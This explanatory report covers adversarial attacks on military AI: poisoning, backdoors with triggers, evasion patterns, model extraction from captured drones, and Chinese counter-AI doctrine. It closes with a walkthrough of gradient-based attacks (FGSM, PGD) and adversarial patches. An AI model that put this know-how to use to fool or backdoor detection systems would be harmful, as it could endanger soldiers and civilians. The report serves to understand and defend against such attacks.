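# Adversarial attacks on military AI and why their stakes are higher than in commercial use

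## Military AI systems and the ways to attack them

Adversarial attacks on military AI are attempts by an enemy to make an armed force's machine-learning systems fail, give wrong answers or reveal secrets. Machine learning means fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and the attacks exploit that dependence on examples. An enemy can also jam a drone's radio or break into the computer that runs the software, but these are ordinary electronic warfare and hacking, which would work just as well against a system without AI.

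Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on the learned part of an AI system, and much of its early work concerned civilian software. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, date the first poisoning attacks, which corrupt the examples a model learns from, to 2006 and 2008. Those attacks targeted programs that recognise computer worms and spam email. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued their taxonomy in March 2025 to give the field a common vocabulary.

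### What armed forces use AI for

By 2017, US drones were recording video faster than analysts could watch it, so the Defense Department started Project Maven, its best-known AI effort, to get software that would mark the vehicles and equipment in the footage (Pierson, 2026, *Sensing the Threat*). The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite and aerial imagery, took over that part of the work in January 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the Maven models now detect and identify objects for military users in several locations, and that the agency passes the detections on to other platforms. But Pierson, a former NGA director for analysis, writes that as of January 2026, US analysts still did most of their scanning by hand. That limits what an attacker can gain, since fooling a detector does little harm where a person looks at every frame anyway.

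Onboard guidance puts similar software inside the weapon. Ukraine's mid-range drones, which hit targets up to 200 kilometres behind the front, are a current example. *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) describes how a human operator first flies the drone to a chosen area. The onboard computer then takes over and navigates by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite pictures, because Russian jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable. According to a Ukrainian defence ministry statement reported in *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (Konyk, 2026), if the target is an air-defence position, the software picks out the launcher or radar, marks it and steers the dive. It also compares shape, surface and engine heat to tell real equipment from decoys.

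It is less clear how much of this a person supervises. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, a human operator makes the final decision on which target to engage, and a drone that has locked on can continue to the target after jamming cuts its link to the operator. Once the link is lost, nobody can notice that the drone has locked onto the wrong thing.

Intelligence agencies have too much to read as well as too much to watch. The US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, takes in vast amounts of data every day. David Imbordino, the head of its cybersecurity directorate, said in September 2026 that the agency was looking at how AI could help it "triage so much more" (Defense One, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026). His remark describes an ambition more than a finished system. The Defense Intelligence Agency has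 gone further. GovCIO Media reported on its 90-day push to build a platform where staff can query both language models (models that take in text and produce text) and the agency's older databases, and get the results together.

The last category is decision-support systems, which gather and analyse data and suggest actions to commanders. The leading US example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which is separate from NGA Maven, a set of models that find objects in images. The Maven Smart System combines many streams of data and intelligence for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official told a conference the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The growth came during the war with Iran. In March, the deputy defence secretary ordered the department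 to make the system a programme of record, meaning a permanent programme with its own budget line. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) lists Russia, China and Israel among the other countries adopting such systems.

### How an object detector works

Surveillance and drone guidance both depend on object detectors, models that locate and label objects in an image. Their output can also feed into decision-support systems.

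A computer represents an image as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. The image may come from an ordinary camera, a radar or an infrared sensor. A detector performs a long series of calculations on these numbers to produce a short list of objects, each with a name and a box marking its location. The result depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called the model's weights, which are useless for the task before training.

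Training sets the model's weights. People draw a box around each object of interest in many images and label it with a name such as "tank", "launcher" or "lorry". The training program runs an image through the model, compares the model's boxes and labels with the human ones, and computes a single number, called the loss, that measures how far off the model was. It shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, then repeats the process with the next images. When, after many passes through the images, the loss barely falls any further, the developers test the model on images not used in training. If they are satisfied with the results, they freeze the weights and deploy the model.

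The model learns whichever pixel patterns happened to accompany the label "launcher" in its training images, without being given a definition of a launcher. These patterns may differ from the features a person would use, and most attacks in this field exploit that difference.

A detector is only as good as the labelled images it learns from, and good military images are scarce. Ukraine has an unusually large supply. Its Ministry of Defence lets Ukrainian arms companies train models on Avengers Labs, a platform with 5 million annotated battlefield frames. In contrast, security classification rules routinely keep US developers from the data they would need to retrain a model, Pierson writes. A detector also needs negative examples, which are pictures of things that resemble a target but are not one. Labels must be specific too. An analyst may only need to know that a picture shows a tank, but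 for targeting, the difference between a T-72 and the newer T-90 has operational and legal consequences. Because the enemy keeps modifying its equipment, a model trained on last year's pictures becomes outdated. Pierson contrasts these conditions with commercial settings, where developers can tolerate errors and correct them as they go.

The detector proposes many candidate boxes for each image and gives each one a score between 0 and 1 for every name it has learned. One candidate might score 0.83 for "launcher" and 0.12 for "lorry". The software discards near-duplicates and displays only the boxes whose best score clears a threshold, say 0.6. The analyst sees a rectangle with "launcher, 83%" beside it, and can safely read that figure as a probability only if somebody has checked, on similar images, that boxes with that score are right about 83% of the time.

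A detector can miss a real target (a false negative) or report a target where there is none (a false positive). Raising its confidence threshold, for example to 0.9, reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more launchers. Detectors make both errors even without enemy interference. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports that Avengers Labs detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in the video streams of its combat system, at 2.2 seconds per item. That means it misses 30%, and the ministry gives no figure for false positives. Measuring the effect of an attack requires a baseline of this kind, because a missed launcher is not in itself a sign of tampering.

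### What an attacker may want

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the property of the system they target. In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system work against its purpose and produce outputs that serve the attacker. In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted information about the model, such as its training data, weights or design. "Privacy" is an odd word in a military setting, where secrets about equipment are more often at risk than personal details. The traditional term in computer security is "confidentiality", as Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge, but researchers who study attacks on AI have settled on "privacy".

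An attack's goal is separate from its timing. An evasion attack comes after deployment, when the attacker leaves the model alone and changes what it senses or reads. A poisoning attack comes during training, when the attacker alters the data, the labels or the model itself. Either can cause an integrity violation. Poisoning can also cause an availability breakdown if it spoils the training so badly that the model is useless.

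A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which a model learns a hidden rule during training that makes it fail when a chosen trigger appears. The attacker has to put the trigger in the training examples and later present it to the finished model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other attack in the literature requires control of both the training data and the finished model's inputs.

The taxonomy has a separate branch for language models. It includes the same three goals and a fourth, misuse, which means getting around the restrictions that developers place on a model. It also includes prompt injection, a method that is not available against object detectors. The attacker places text in material that a language model reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction.

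### What the attacker knows and can touch

The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge, including the system's design and training data. A black-box attack assumes little or no knowledge of the internals, though the attacker may be able to query the model and see its outputs. Many cases fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the design but not the weights. Attackers also differ in their access. They may control some of the training data (with or without the labels), the model's weights, its source code or the inputs it receives in use, or they may only be able to query it.

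Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces open to any normal user. They see white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. That ranking suits a commercial service with a public website better than a classified detector, because the enemy has no interface to query until it recovers a drone carrying the detector.

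The published evidence leans towards white-box attacks. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, acknowledged in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that most demonstrations had taken place in laboratories, where researchers had complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. Such results do not necessarily show how well an attack would work in a real operation. The article announced SABER, a 24-month programme to build a team that attacks the US military's own AI-enabled ground and air vehicles under battlefield conditions. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said that no well-developed capability existed for testing deployed battlefield systems in this way.

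### An invented case: the missile launcher

Suppose an army flies surveillance drones along a border, and an onboard detector marks one type of truck-mounted missile launcher. Detections with a confidence score above 0.6 go to an analyst, who passes the convincing ones to a commander. The launchers belong to the country across the border, which wants to avoid losing them.

The launchers' owner might settle for an availability breakdown, leaving the army without a working detector on the night the launchers move. Vassilev and colleagues include energy-latency attacks under this goal. These use inputs that make a model take far more time or power than usual. The owner could spread patterned sheets over the fields, so that the detector proposes a flood of candidate boxes and the small computer on the drone falls minutes behind the video. A cruder method is to poison the training images so broadly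 that the finished detector marks barns and buses as launchers until the analysts switch it off. Either way, the army knows it has lost the detector and can go back to watching the video by eye.

An army may not notice an integrity violation. For example, the owner of several launchers could fix a printed pattern to the roof of each one, calculated to lower its "launcher" score from 0.83 to 0.31. The system then draws no box around the launcher, which gives the analyst a false negative. Unlike a camouflage net, the pattern might leave the launcher plainly visible to a person looking at the same frame. A different pattern on the roof of a milk tanker could raise its "launcher" score to 0.9, and this false positive may lead the army to waste a missile and kill the driver.

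These are all evasion attacks. The owner could get the same false negative by poisoning, but would have to start many months earlier and have an accomplice at the firm that labels the army's images. The accomplice adds a few hundred pictures of launchers with an orange square on the roof and labels them "lorry", so the detector learns to classify launchers with that square as lorries. The detector works well in the army's tests because the test pictures contain no orange squares, but it misses the launcher once the owner paints an orange square on its roof.

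A privacy compromise extracts information from the detector without impairing it. If one of the drones crash-lands across the border, the adversary's engineers may be able to feed pictures into its computer and read the scores, depending on how well the army has locked the hardware. They could then test photographs of every launcher variant to find out which ones the detector recognises. They could also attempt membership inference, which tests whether a particular picture was in the training set. A positive result for a photograph from inside one of their own depots would suggest that somebody had leaked it. Property inference, which recovers general features of the training data, might reveal that it contains hardly any snow, which would suggest moving the launchers in winter.

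The engineers can also record the detector's outputs for many thousands of pictures and train their own model to reproduce them, which is called model extraction. They can then test patterns for the launcher's roof on this copy without risking a vehicle, print the best one, and hope that it also works on the original detector.

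## How military threat models differ from commercial ones

Much of the research on adversarial attacks concerns commercial services, such as a spam filter that a criminal wants to get past. Military models face a different kind of attacker. In the table below, the defender is whoever relies on the model, and the attacker is whoever tries to make it fail. If a model is steering a bomb, the side that launched the bomb is therefore the defender, and a target who tries to fool the model is the attacker.

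| | Commercial system | Military system | Who benefits in the military case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim, budget and patience | Usually money, so the attack has to pay for itself soon | Saving one's own forces or wasting the enemy's; a state can pay for years of work | Attacker |
| Legal status | Usually a crime | Usually an accepted act of war | Attacker |
| Control over what the model sees | Full control of any file the attacker submits | Control of vehicles and ground, but not of the camera or the pixels | Mixed |
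| Queries to the model | Often cheap and plentiful | None, unless hardware or software falls into enemy hands | Defender |
| Feedback on success | Quick and clear | Slow and ambiguous, except when a weapon visibly misses | Mostly defender |
| Capture of hardware | Online models stay on the company's servers, but anyone can buy a product with a model inside | Any lost drone may carry its model to the enemy | Attacker |
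| Patching | The company updates its own servers | Installing a fix takes hours, but noticing the attack may take far longer | Mostly attacker |
| Disclosure of flaws | Researchers often warn the vendor, then publish | Each side hides what it finds | Mixed |

### Money, patience and law

Spammers want to reach enough inboxes to make a profit. If one mail provider's filter stops them, they can try another, and they drop any trick that costs more than it earns. The owner of the missile launchers in the invented case has only one army to fool, and losing the launchers could mean losing a battle, so it may be reasonable to have a team of engineers spend months on defeating a single detector.

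A state may also want effects that would earn a criminal nothing. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, explain that intruders traditionally want wider access and secret data. When a system contains an AI model, they can also try to slow the model down, make it less accurate or flood the system with false positives. False positives are particularly useful in war because analysts have to check them, which leaves fewer analysts to look for real targets such as missile launchers.

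Someone who tricks a bank's fraud detector risks prison, which deters some people and forces the rest to work in secret. An army that tricks an enemy's targeting software generally commits no crime if it follows the rules on deception in war. It can therefore recruit specialists, buy equipment and rehearse the attack in exercises. US military writers treat this as normal competition. An article from NDU Press (2026), the US National Defense University's publisher, describes the effort to "degrade and defeat adversary analytics" as already under way and accelerating.

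### The scene and the pixels

Many well-known attacks make a tiny change to every pixel of an image. Someone who uploads a picture to a website can do this easily because they supply the file. On a battlefield, the defender owns the camera, and the image goes from the camera to the model without the enemy having access to it.

In the 2022 RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues considered what adversarial attacks mean for the US Defense Department. They imagined one side searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted signals. To alter pixels in the camera images, the asset's owner would first have to break into the searchers' network, and an intruder with that access could do more damage in other ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore assumed that a realistic attacker has to change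 something physical, for example with paint, stickers or reflective surfaces.

This is a good reason not to treat pixel attacks as the main danger, but it does not rule them out. An intruder who quietly edits a few images, instead of wiping the server and revealing the break-in, may keep their access for months. Zhang and colleagues themselves acknowledge this possibility. The best protection is ordinary network security, which an army needs whether or not it uses AI.

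A military attacker can change the physical scene far more freely than most commercial attackers can. Someone trying to confuse a self-driving car can put a sticker on a stop sign but cannot rebuild the street. A military attacker trying to confuse a drone that is looking for its launchers can paint them, cover them, heat them, move them at night and park dummies beside them. However, it cannot decide where the drone flies. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attacker controls neither the angle of view nor the size at which the target appears in the image. A printed pattern therefore has to work from whatever height and direction the drone approaches.

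Not all military inputs are well protected. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied public requests for bids from the Chinese armed forces. Some were for decision-support systems that would collect news and social media posts from the open web. Anyone can publish there, so an enemy could feed such a system false material without breaking into anything.

### Secrecy and queries

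An attacker with access to a commercial model can work by trial and error, changing the input after each answer. An enemy cannot query a classified detector this way, and the detector's training images are secret too. To design an adversarial pattern, the enemy must collect and label its own pictures, train a substitute model and hope that an attack on the substitute also works on the real one. Zhang and colleagues found that the less the attacker knows, the more resources this work takes. They advise armies to guard their training data and the details of their models.

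That secrecy is weaker when the army builds on public software. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Russian developers adapt foreign models whose weights are free to download. The V2U, a Russian drone that selects its own targets, reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a widely available object detector. An enemy who knows this can download the same design and build a substitute model. The substitute would lack the weights that the Russian developers produced with their own images, but it would be much closer to the original than a model built without knowing the design.

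An enemy may also be able to learn about a military AI system from civilian products. The Russian company ZALA Aero makes the Lancet attack drone as well as drones that inspect energy facilities and look for fires. A Lancet operator told an interviewer about an AI feature called "Ira" that can take over in the last part of an attack. CSIS traced the name to IRRA, the image-analysis software in ZALA's civilian drones, and concluded that the two probably share an architecture. If so, an enemy could learn about the Lancet by studying a civilian drone. The evidence is thin, though, since it consists of one operator's account and a similar name.

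### What a downed drone gives away

A company that offers its model online can keep the weights on its own servers, but a drone that has to find targets despite jamming must carry its model's weights on board. Armies send one-way attack drones into enemy territory, and some fail to explode, so the enemy may recover them with the weights still on board.

If engineers recover a drone's computer and its files are not encrypted, they may be able to copy the code, the list of object names and the weights. These files would give them white-box rather than black-box access to the model. They could run it on their own machines as often as they like, read scores that the drone never displayed, and compute gradients. A gradient measures how a tiny change to each pixel would raise or lower the model's score, so the engineers could work out which changes would do the most damage.

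Encryption makes this harder. If the computer still starts, the engineers may have to resort to querying it with pictures, as in the invented case. That is still a black-box attack, but with unlimited queries. A badly burnt computer may reveal only which chip the manufacturer used.

Ukraine has recovered several Russian weapons with computers suited to AI. In June 2025, its defence intelligence agency described the V2U, a drone Russia was using on the Sumy front in north-eastern Ukraine. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reported that the drone's Chinese minicomputer used an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module that can run AI models on live video. Later that month, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reported the same module and an infrared camera in a new version of the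 Shahed-136 that Ukrainian forces had shot down in the Sumy region. In August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) also reported the module in the S-71 Monochrome cruise missile, but said only that it "may indicate" the use of AI.

To learn what a weapon was looking for, investigators need its software as well as its chip, and in at least two cases they seem to have read some of it. CSIS mentions an analysis of software from recovered V2Us suggesting that Russia was working on a courier version of the drone. The other case, which is better documented, involves a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone that killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. It had a camera and a Jetson Orin but no antenna for contact with an operator. According to Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026), Ukrainian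 officials said the module was not encrypted. Experts could see the terrain images the drone used to navigate, and they examined code showing what kinds of targets it had been trained to recognise.

The Insider adds that these targets reportedly included propane tanks. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) considers the readable code much stronger evidence than earlier finds of the same chip, because the code shows what the hardware was doing. But all three outlets draw on one New York Times investigation, so they do not confirm each other. That investigation relied heavily on Ukrainian officials and experts, but its reporters also photographed Nvidia modules in the wreckage of two drones, and Nvidia confirmed the type.

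These accounts contain no claim that Ukrainian engineers copied the weights or used them to design an adversarial pattern. A captured drone could make such an attack possible, but Ukraine has not publicly demonstrated one.

A list of targets is useful to a defender even without the model's weights. A city that knows the drones target propane tanks can screen the tanks or move them. Knowing what type of software is on board also helps. CSIS describes the Molniya's usual guidance as much simpler than an object detector. Once an operator has chosen a target, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without identifying the object. A pattern designed to lower a "launcher" score would probably have no effect because the software computes no such score, but smoke might work better.

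Full knowledge of a model also gives an attacker a limited advantage. Zhang and colleagues found that, on a small test model, an attack with full knowledge lowered accuracy by only 10 percentage points more than an attack without it. Capturing a drone would improve an attacker's chances, but the attack might succeed anyway.

The defender can replace a stolen model. Zhang and colleagues tested a precaution they call shelved models, in which the army divides its training images into several parts, trains a separate model on each part and deploys only one. If the enemy steals that model, the army switches to another, and the enemy's white-box attack becomes a weaker black-box attack. But each model learns from fewer images. Under a black-box attack, a model trained on all the images was right 18% of the time, compared with 10–12% for models trained on a third of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest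 the method only where a white-box attack is very likely, as it may well be for an army that sends thousands of drones across the front line.

Commercial firms have a similar problem when they put a model in a phone or a car, because an attacker can buy the product and take it apart. Military systems differ most from commercial models that run only on a company's servers.

### Feedback, repair and disclosure

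A spammer can send a message to their own account and know within minutes whether the filter let it through. An army that puts a pattern on the roofs of its missile launchers to fool an enemy detector can only judge the pattern by whether the launchers are attacked. If no missile arrives, the pattern may have worked, but clouds may also have hidden the launcher, the enemy may have been short of missiles, or an analyst may have spotted the launcher and decided to track it. The army could rely on a useless pattern for weeks without knowing it.

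Self-guided weapons can reverse this. CSIS reports that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, while those recovered in October and November could not communicate with the outside. Without a radio link there is nothing to jam, but the drone also cannot send back video. If it dives at a decoy, the defenders can see the mistake and collect the wreckage, while the attackers may learn only that the drone is gone. Even so, Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told the New York Times that the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes in order to fix them, as DroneXL reports.

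Zhang and colleagues estimated that repairing a military model after an attack would take days to weeks to develop a software patch or a new tactic, hours to install the patch, and weeks to train people to work differently. They could not estimate how long it would take to notice the attack, because that depends on luck, how often people check the model's results, and whether statistical warnings go off. Once the army knows about a particular trick, updating the model to resist it is often trivial.

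False negatives are hard to notice because they leave little evidence. If a bank's software misses a fraud, the customer usually complains, but an army may not learn that its detector missed a launcher until the launcher fires. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radar and radio equipment. The advantage went to whichever side was quicker to realise that a device no longer worked and replace it.

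Some armies want to repair their models near the front. The Russian company Kronshtadt offers a system called Mushtra-E that retrains a drone's image-recognition models on new footage and reinstalls them. The version for units in the field accepts data only from the user's own aircraft, which should make it harder for an enemy to insert poisoned images. However, CSIS found no public confirmation that Kronshtadt's AI software was running on its operational drones, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

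Cheap, single-use drones are a simpler solution, because the manufacturer can install a new model in the next batch and never has to update the old ones. This favours an army that can retrain its models quickly. It would help US forces less as long as classification rules keep developers from seeing the images they need, a problem Pierson describes.

Commercial defenders also get help from outsiders, who often report flaws in widely used programs to the maker and publish them once a fix is available. Smith and Ingram give several examples involving AI software, including a flaw in LangChain, a toolkit that connects language models to other programs. The flaw let attackers run any code they liked. It received a public catalogue number in 2023, so every user could check whether they were at risk. Publishing a flaw does not always solve the problem. In early 2024, researchers found more than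 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and a year later people were still finding models there that exploited the same weakness.

All these flaws are in the software around the model. Civilian practice is less mature for weaknesses in what the model has learned. A draft chapter on AI security in defence, published under the name drsezzer, notes that responsible disclosure is not yet established for machine-learning models.

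In war, anyone who finds a flaw has good reason to keep quiet, because disclosure could help the enemy fix its own detectors or fool its opponent's. The defender therefore loses free help from outside researchers, though the attacker also loses published instructions. Ukraine does publish a list of electronic parts found in Russian weapons, and it added 35 entries in August 2026, but a list of parts does not show how to fool the model that runs on them.

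### China's plans for "counter-AI warfare"

The best public evidence that a capable state plans to attack military AI comes from China. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a doctrine that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls "counter-AI warfare". PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, set it out in May 2025. The doctrine targets data, algorithms and computing power, and the newspaper argued that attacking all three at once was the most reliable approach.

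Attacks on data include feeding the enemy junk or corrupted examples and changing what its sensors pick up. Coatings and transmitters can make one vehicle look like another on radar or infrared, and the PLA writers also suggest imitating the vibration of a different engine. In this report's terms, corrupted examples that reach the training data are poisoning, and disguised vehicles are evasion.

Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs and what Defense One calls logic tricks, for example to send a system on a fruitless search. PLA commentators also recommend studying how an enemy's algorithms make decisions and then manoeuvring in ways the algorithms do not predict. Attacks on computing power range from missile strikes on data centres to filling the air with electromagnetic noise to waste the enemy's computing capacity. These attacks would mostly cause availability breakdowns.

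Many methods of countering military AI are older than machine learning. Armies have long used camouflage, and missiles can destroy any data centre, including one that runs AI. But Chinese doctrine also covers techniques that only work against a learned model. Defense One cites a 2024 study by PLA researchers that lists backdoors and adversarial attacks among the available methods. Chinese military academics expect contests between algorithms to become more important. Pei and Shi (2026), of China's National Defence University, included "algorithm confrontation" in their forecast of how drones would change warfare.

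The PLA also worries about its own models. In April 2025, PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on AI, and it recommended adding deception to simulations so that officers practise overruling bad advice. Such training presumably means the PLA expects its enemies to attack its AI too.

Doctrine describes what the PLA would like to do, but the evidence of what it can do is much weaker. Defense One reports that an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills in August 2023, and describes an exercise in which decoy guns fooled the opposing side. Chinese companies sell inflatable radar vehicles, camouflage that works against several kinds of sensor, and equipment that generates false radar signals. These drills and products show skill in deception, but nearly all of it would also have worked on a human observer. RealSafe, a product of the Chinese company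 RealAI, is a closer match to adversarial attacks because it automatically builds inputs meant to fool a model. RealAI sells it for testing one's own models, but the same skills would be useful for attacking someone else's.

Procurement records suggest that the PLA is still experimenting with AI. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Of those they examined, most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The requests do fit a broader Chinese doctrine of paralysing an enemy by striking its sensors, communications and command systems. However, the collection contains no classified documents, and the most sensitive work on defeating American AI would probably be classified. There is also no recent combat record to draw on, because China has not fought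 a major war since 1979.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Much of the academic literature assumes an attacker who calculates the most damaging change to an input. Apruzzese and colleagues objected that "real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack. Smith and Ingram agree, and add that someone with access to the computer can often achieve the same result more easily by hacking the software around the model.

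*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real attackers cannot see inside or query a deployed network intrusion detector, so simple changes made without that access are more practical than gradient-based attacks. Attackers would face the same obstacles with a classified target detector, so this objection applies to states as much as to criminals, at least until a state captures a drone that carries the detector.

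Attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a study of software that screens files for malicious code, suggests that an attacker could instead make random changes, test each one and keep whichever works best. But the attacker still needs a model to test the changes on, and when a military model is secret, that means a captured copy or a good substitute.

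Cost is a stronger reason to doubt that states will use calculated attacks. Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because cheaper and more effective methods are often available. In their radar example, an army with the right transmitter can insert false information into an enemy's radar image and hide an object from both the software and the human analyst, so it would have little reason to use a signal that fools only the software.

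Still, the objection rests on a search for known cases, which is less informative about states than about criminals. A company may share the details of an attack with researchers, but an army may never find out that it was fooled, and would probably classify the incident if it did. States can also hire people who know the mathematics, which many criminals cannot afford or do not need to do. The lack of public examples therefore should not reassure an army very much, although none of this shows that a state has used a gradient-based attack in combat.

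Most attackers, including states, will probably try paint, nets, decoys and smoke first, because these are cheap and work against models the attacker has never seen. Computing an adversarial pattern becomes more attractive once a state has recovered a model and expects it to remain in service. The state has to design the pattern only once and can print it for every launcher it owns, which spreads the cost over its whole fleet.

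## How an evasion attack is made

The owner of the missile launchers in the invented case wants a pattern that lowers the detector's score. To compute one, the owner's engineers need a model, either a captured copy of the detector or a substitute. They keep the model's weights fixed and adjust the image to increase the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on fixed images.

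### The loss and its gradient

Many image models use a loss called cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the detector gives the launcher's correct label a probability of 0.83, the loss is 0.19. If the owner's pattern cuts that probability to 0.31, the loss rises to 1.17. Increasing the loss makes the model less sure of the correct label.

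To choose how to change each pixel, an attacker computes the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker then brightens the pixels with positive numbers and darkens those with negative ones. A program computes the whole list at once by working backwards through the model's operations, from the loss to the pixels. Brightening one pixel at a time and measuring the loss would take a separate run of the model for each of a photograph's millions of pixels. Training uses the same backward pass to calculate adjustments to the weights, so ordinary machine-learning software can already do it.

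### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the gradient into a one-line recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, x′ is the altered image, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function reduces each number in the gradient to +1 or −1, so every pixel moves up or down by exactly ε (epsilon), the maximum change per pixel, which the attacker chooses.

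The attack can discard the sizes of the gradient's entries because the only limit is on how much each pixel changes. As long as the loss changes linearly with the pixel values, the attacker does best by changing every pixel by the full amount allowed, even those that matter little.

Goodfellow and colleagues changed how GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled an image by altering the pixels by about the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image. In a larger test on small photographs of everyday objects, a different network mislabelled 87% of the altered images, with an average probability of 97% for the wrong labels. A confidence threshold like the 0.6 in the invented case would have let most of these errors through.

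### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a very simple detector multiplies the brightness of each pixel in an image by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "launcher" and a negative total means "no launcher". The image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Half the weights are positive and half negative, with an average size of 0.01. The unaltered image of a launcher scores +2.

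An attacker who can edit the file subtracts 0.03 from the brightness of every pixel with a positive weight and adds 0.03 to that of every pixel with a negative weight. That is about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image, which a person would hardly notice. Each change lowers the score by an average of 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003. Together, the 10,000 changes lower it by 3, from +2 to −1, so the system no longer detects the launcher.

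If the attacker changed each pixel by 0.03 in a random direction, most of the effects would cancel out, and the typical shift would be only about 0.03, a hundredth as much. This is why a model can work well with a grainy camera and still fail against a faint calculated pattern.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks fail for the same reason, because they behave almost like this simple sum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the path from a clean image to its altered version crossed many separate linear pieces, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the image. The example therefore shows how small changes can accumulate but does not fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable. NIST's 2025 taxonomy mentions another possible explanation, that models rely on features that do not match human perception,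 but the attack works whichever explanation is right.

### Repeating the step

Because a real network is not linear, its gradient changes as the image changes. One large step can therefore go in a direction that stops being useful halfway. The repeated form, called projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x(t+1) = Clip[x(t) + α · sign(∇L at x(t))]

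The step size α is smaller than ε. "Clip" means that if a pixel moves more than ε from its original value, the program pulls it back to the limit. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.005, a pixel that starts at its original value needs six steps in the same direction to reach the limit.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. An attacker who has the model's weights therefore does not need a lucky starting point, although other methods might still find changes to the image that produce a higher loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes the method as the standard benchmark attack.

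Altering an image in repeated steps is more precise than altering it in one step, but it can make the attack more fragile. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), images altered in one step still fooled the model after being printed and photographed, while images altered in repeated steps did not. The repeated method probably relies on exact pixel values that a printer and a camera do not preserve.

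An attacker who can query a model but can't see its weights can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the image and measuring how the scores change. If the model reveals only its final label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, a figure that applies to altering a single digital image. At one query per second, engineers with a captured drone whose computer still works could run that many in less than 20 minutes. A roof pattern that has to work in many different images would need far more queries.

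### From pixels to patches

The launcher's owner cannot edit the drone's images, and the fields around the launcher may fill most of the frame. Suppose the roof covers 500 of the 10,000 pixels in the simple detector's image. Changing only those pixels by 0.03 would lower the score by 500 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.15, from +2 to +1.85, and the detector would still report a launcher.

However, the owner doesn't have to keep the change small. Bold paint can change each of the 500 pixels by an average of 0.5, half the range from black to white. The score then falls by 500 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 2.5, to −0.5, and the launcher goes undetected again. An adversarial patch works in this way, confining the calculated pattern to one area and making up for the small number of pixels by changing each one a great deal.

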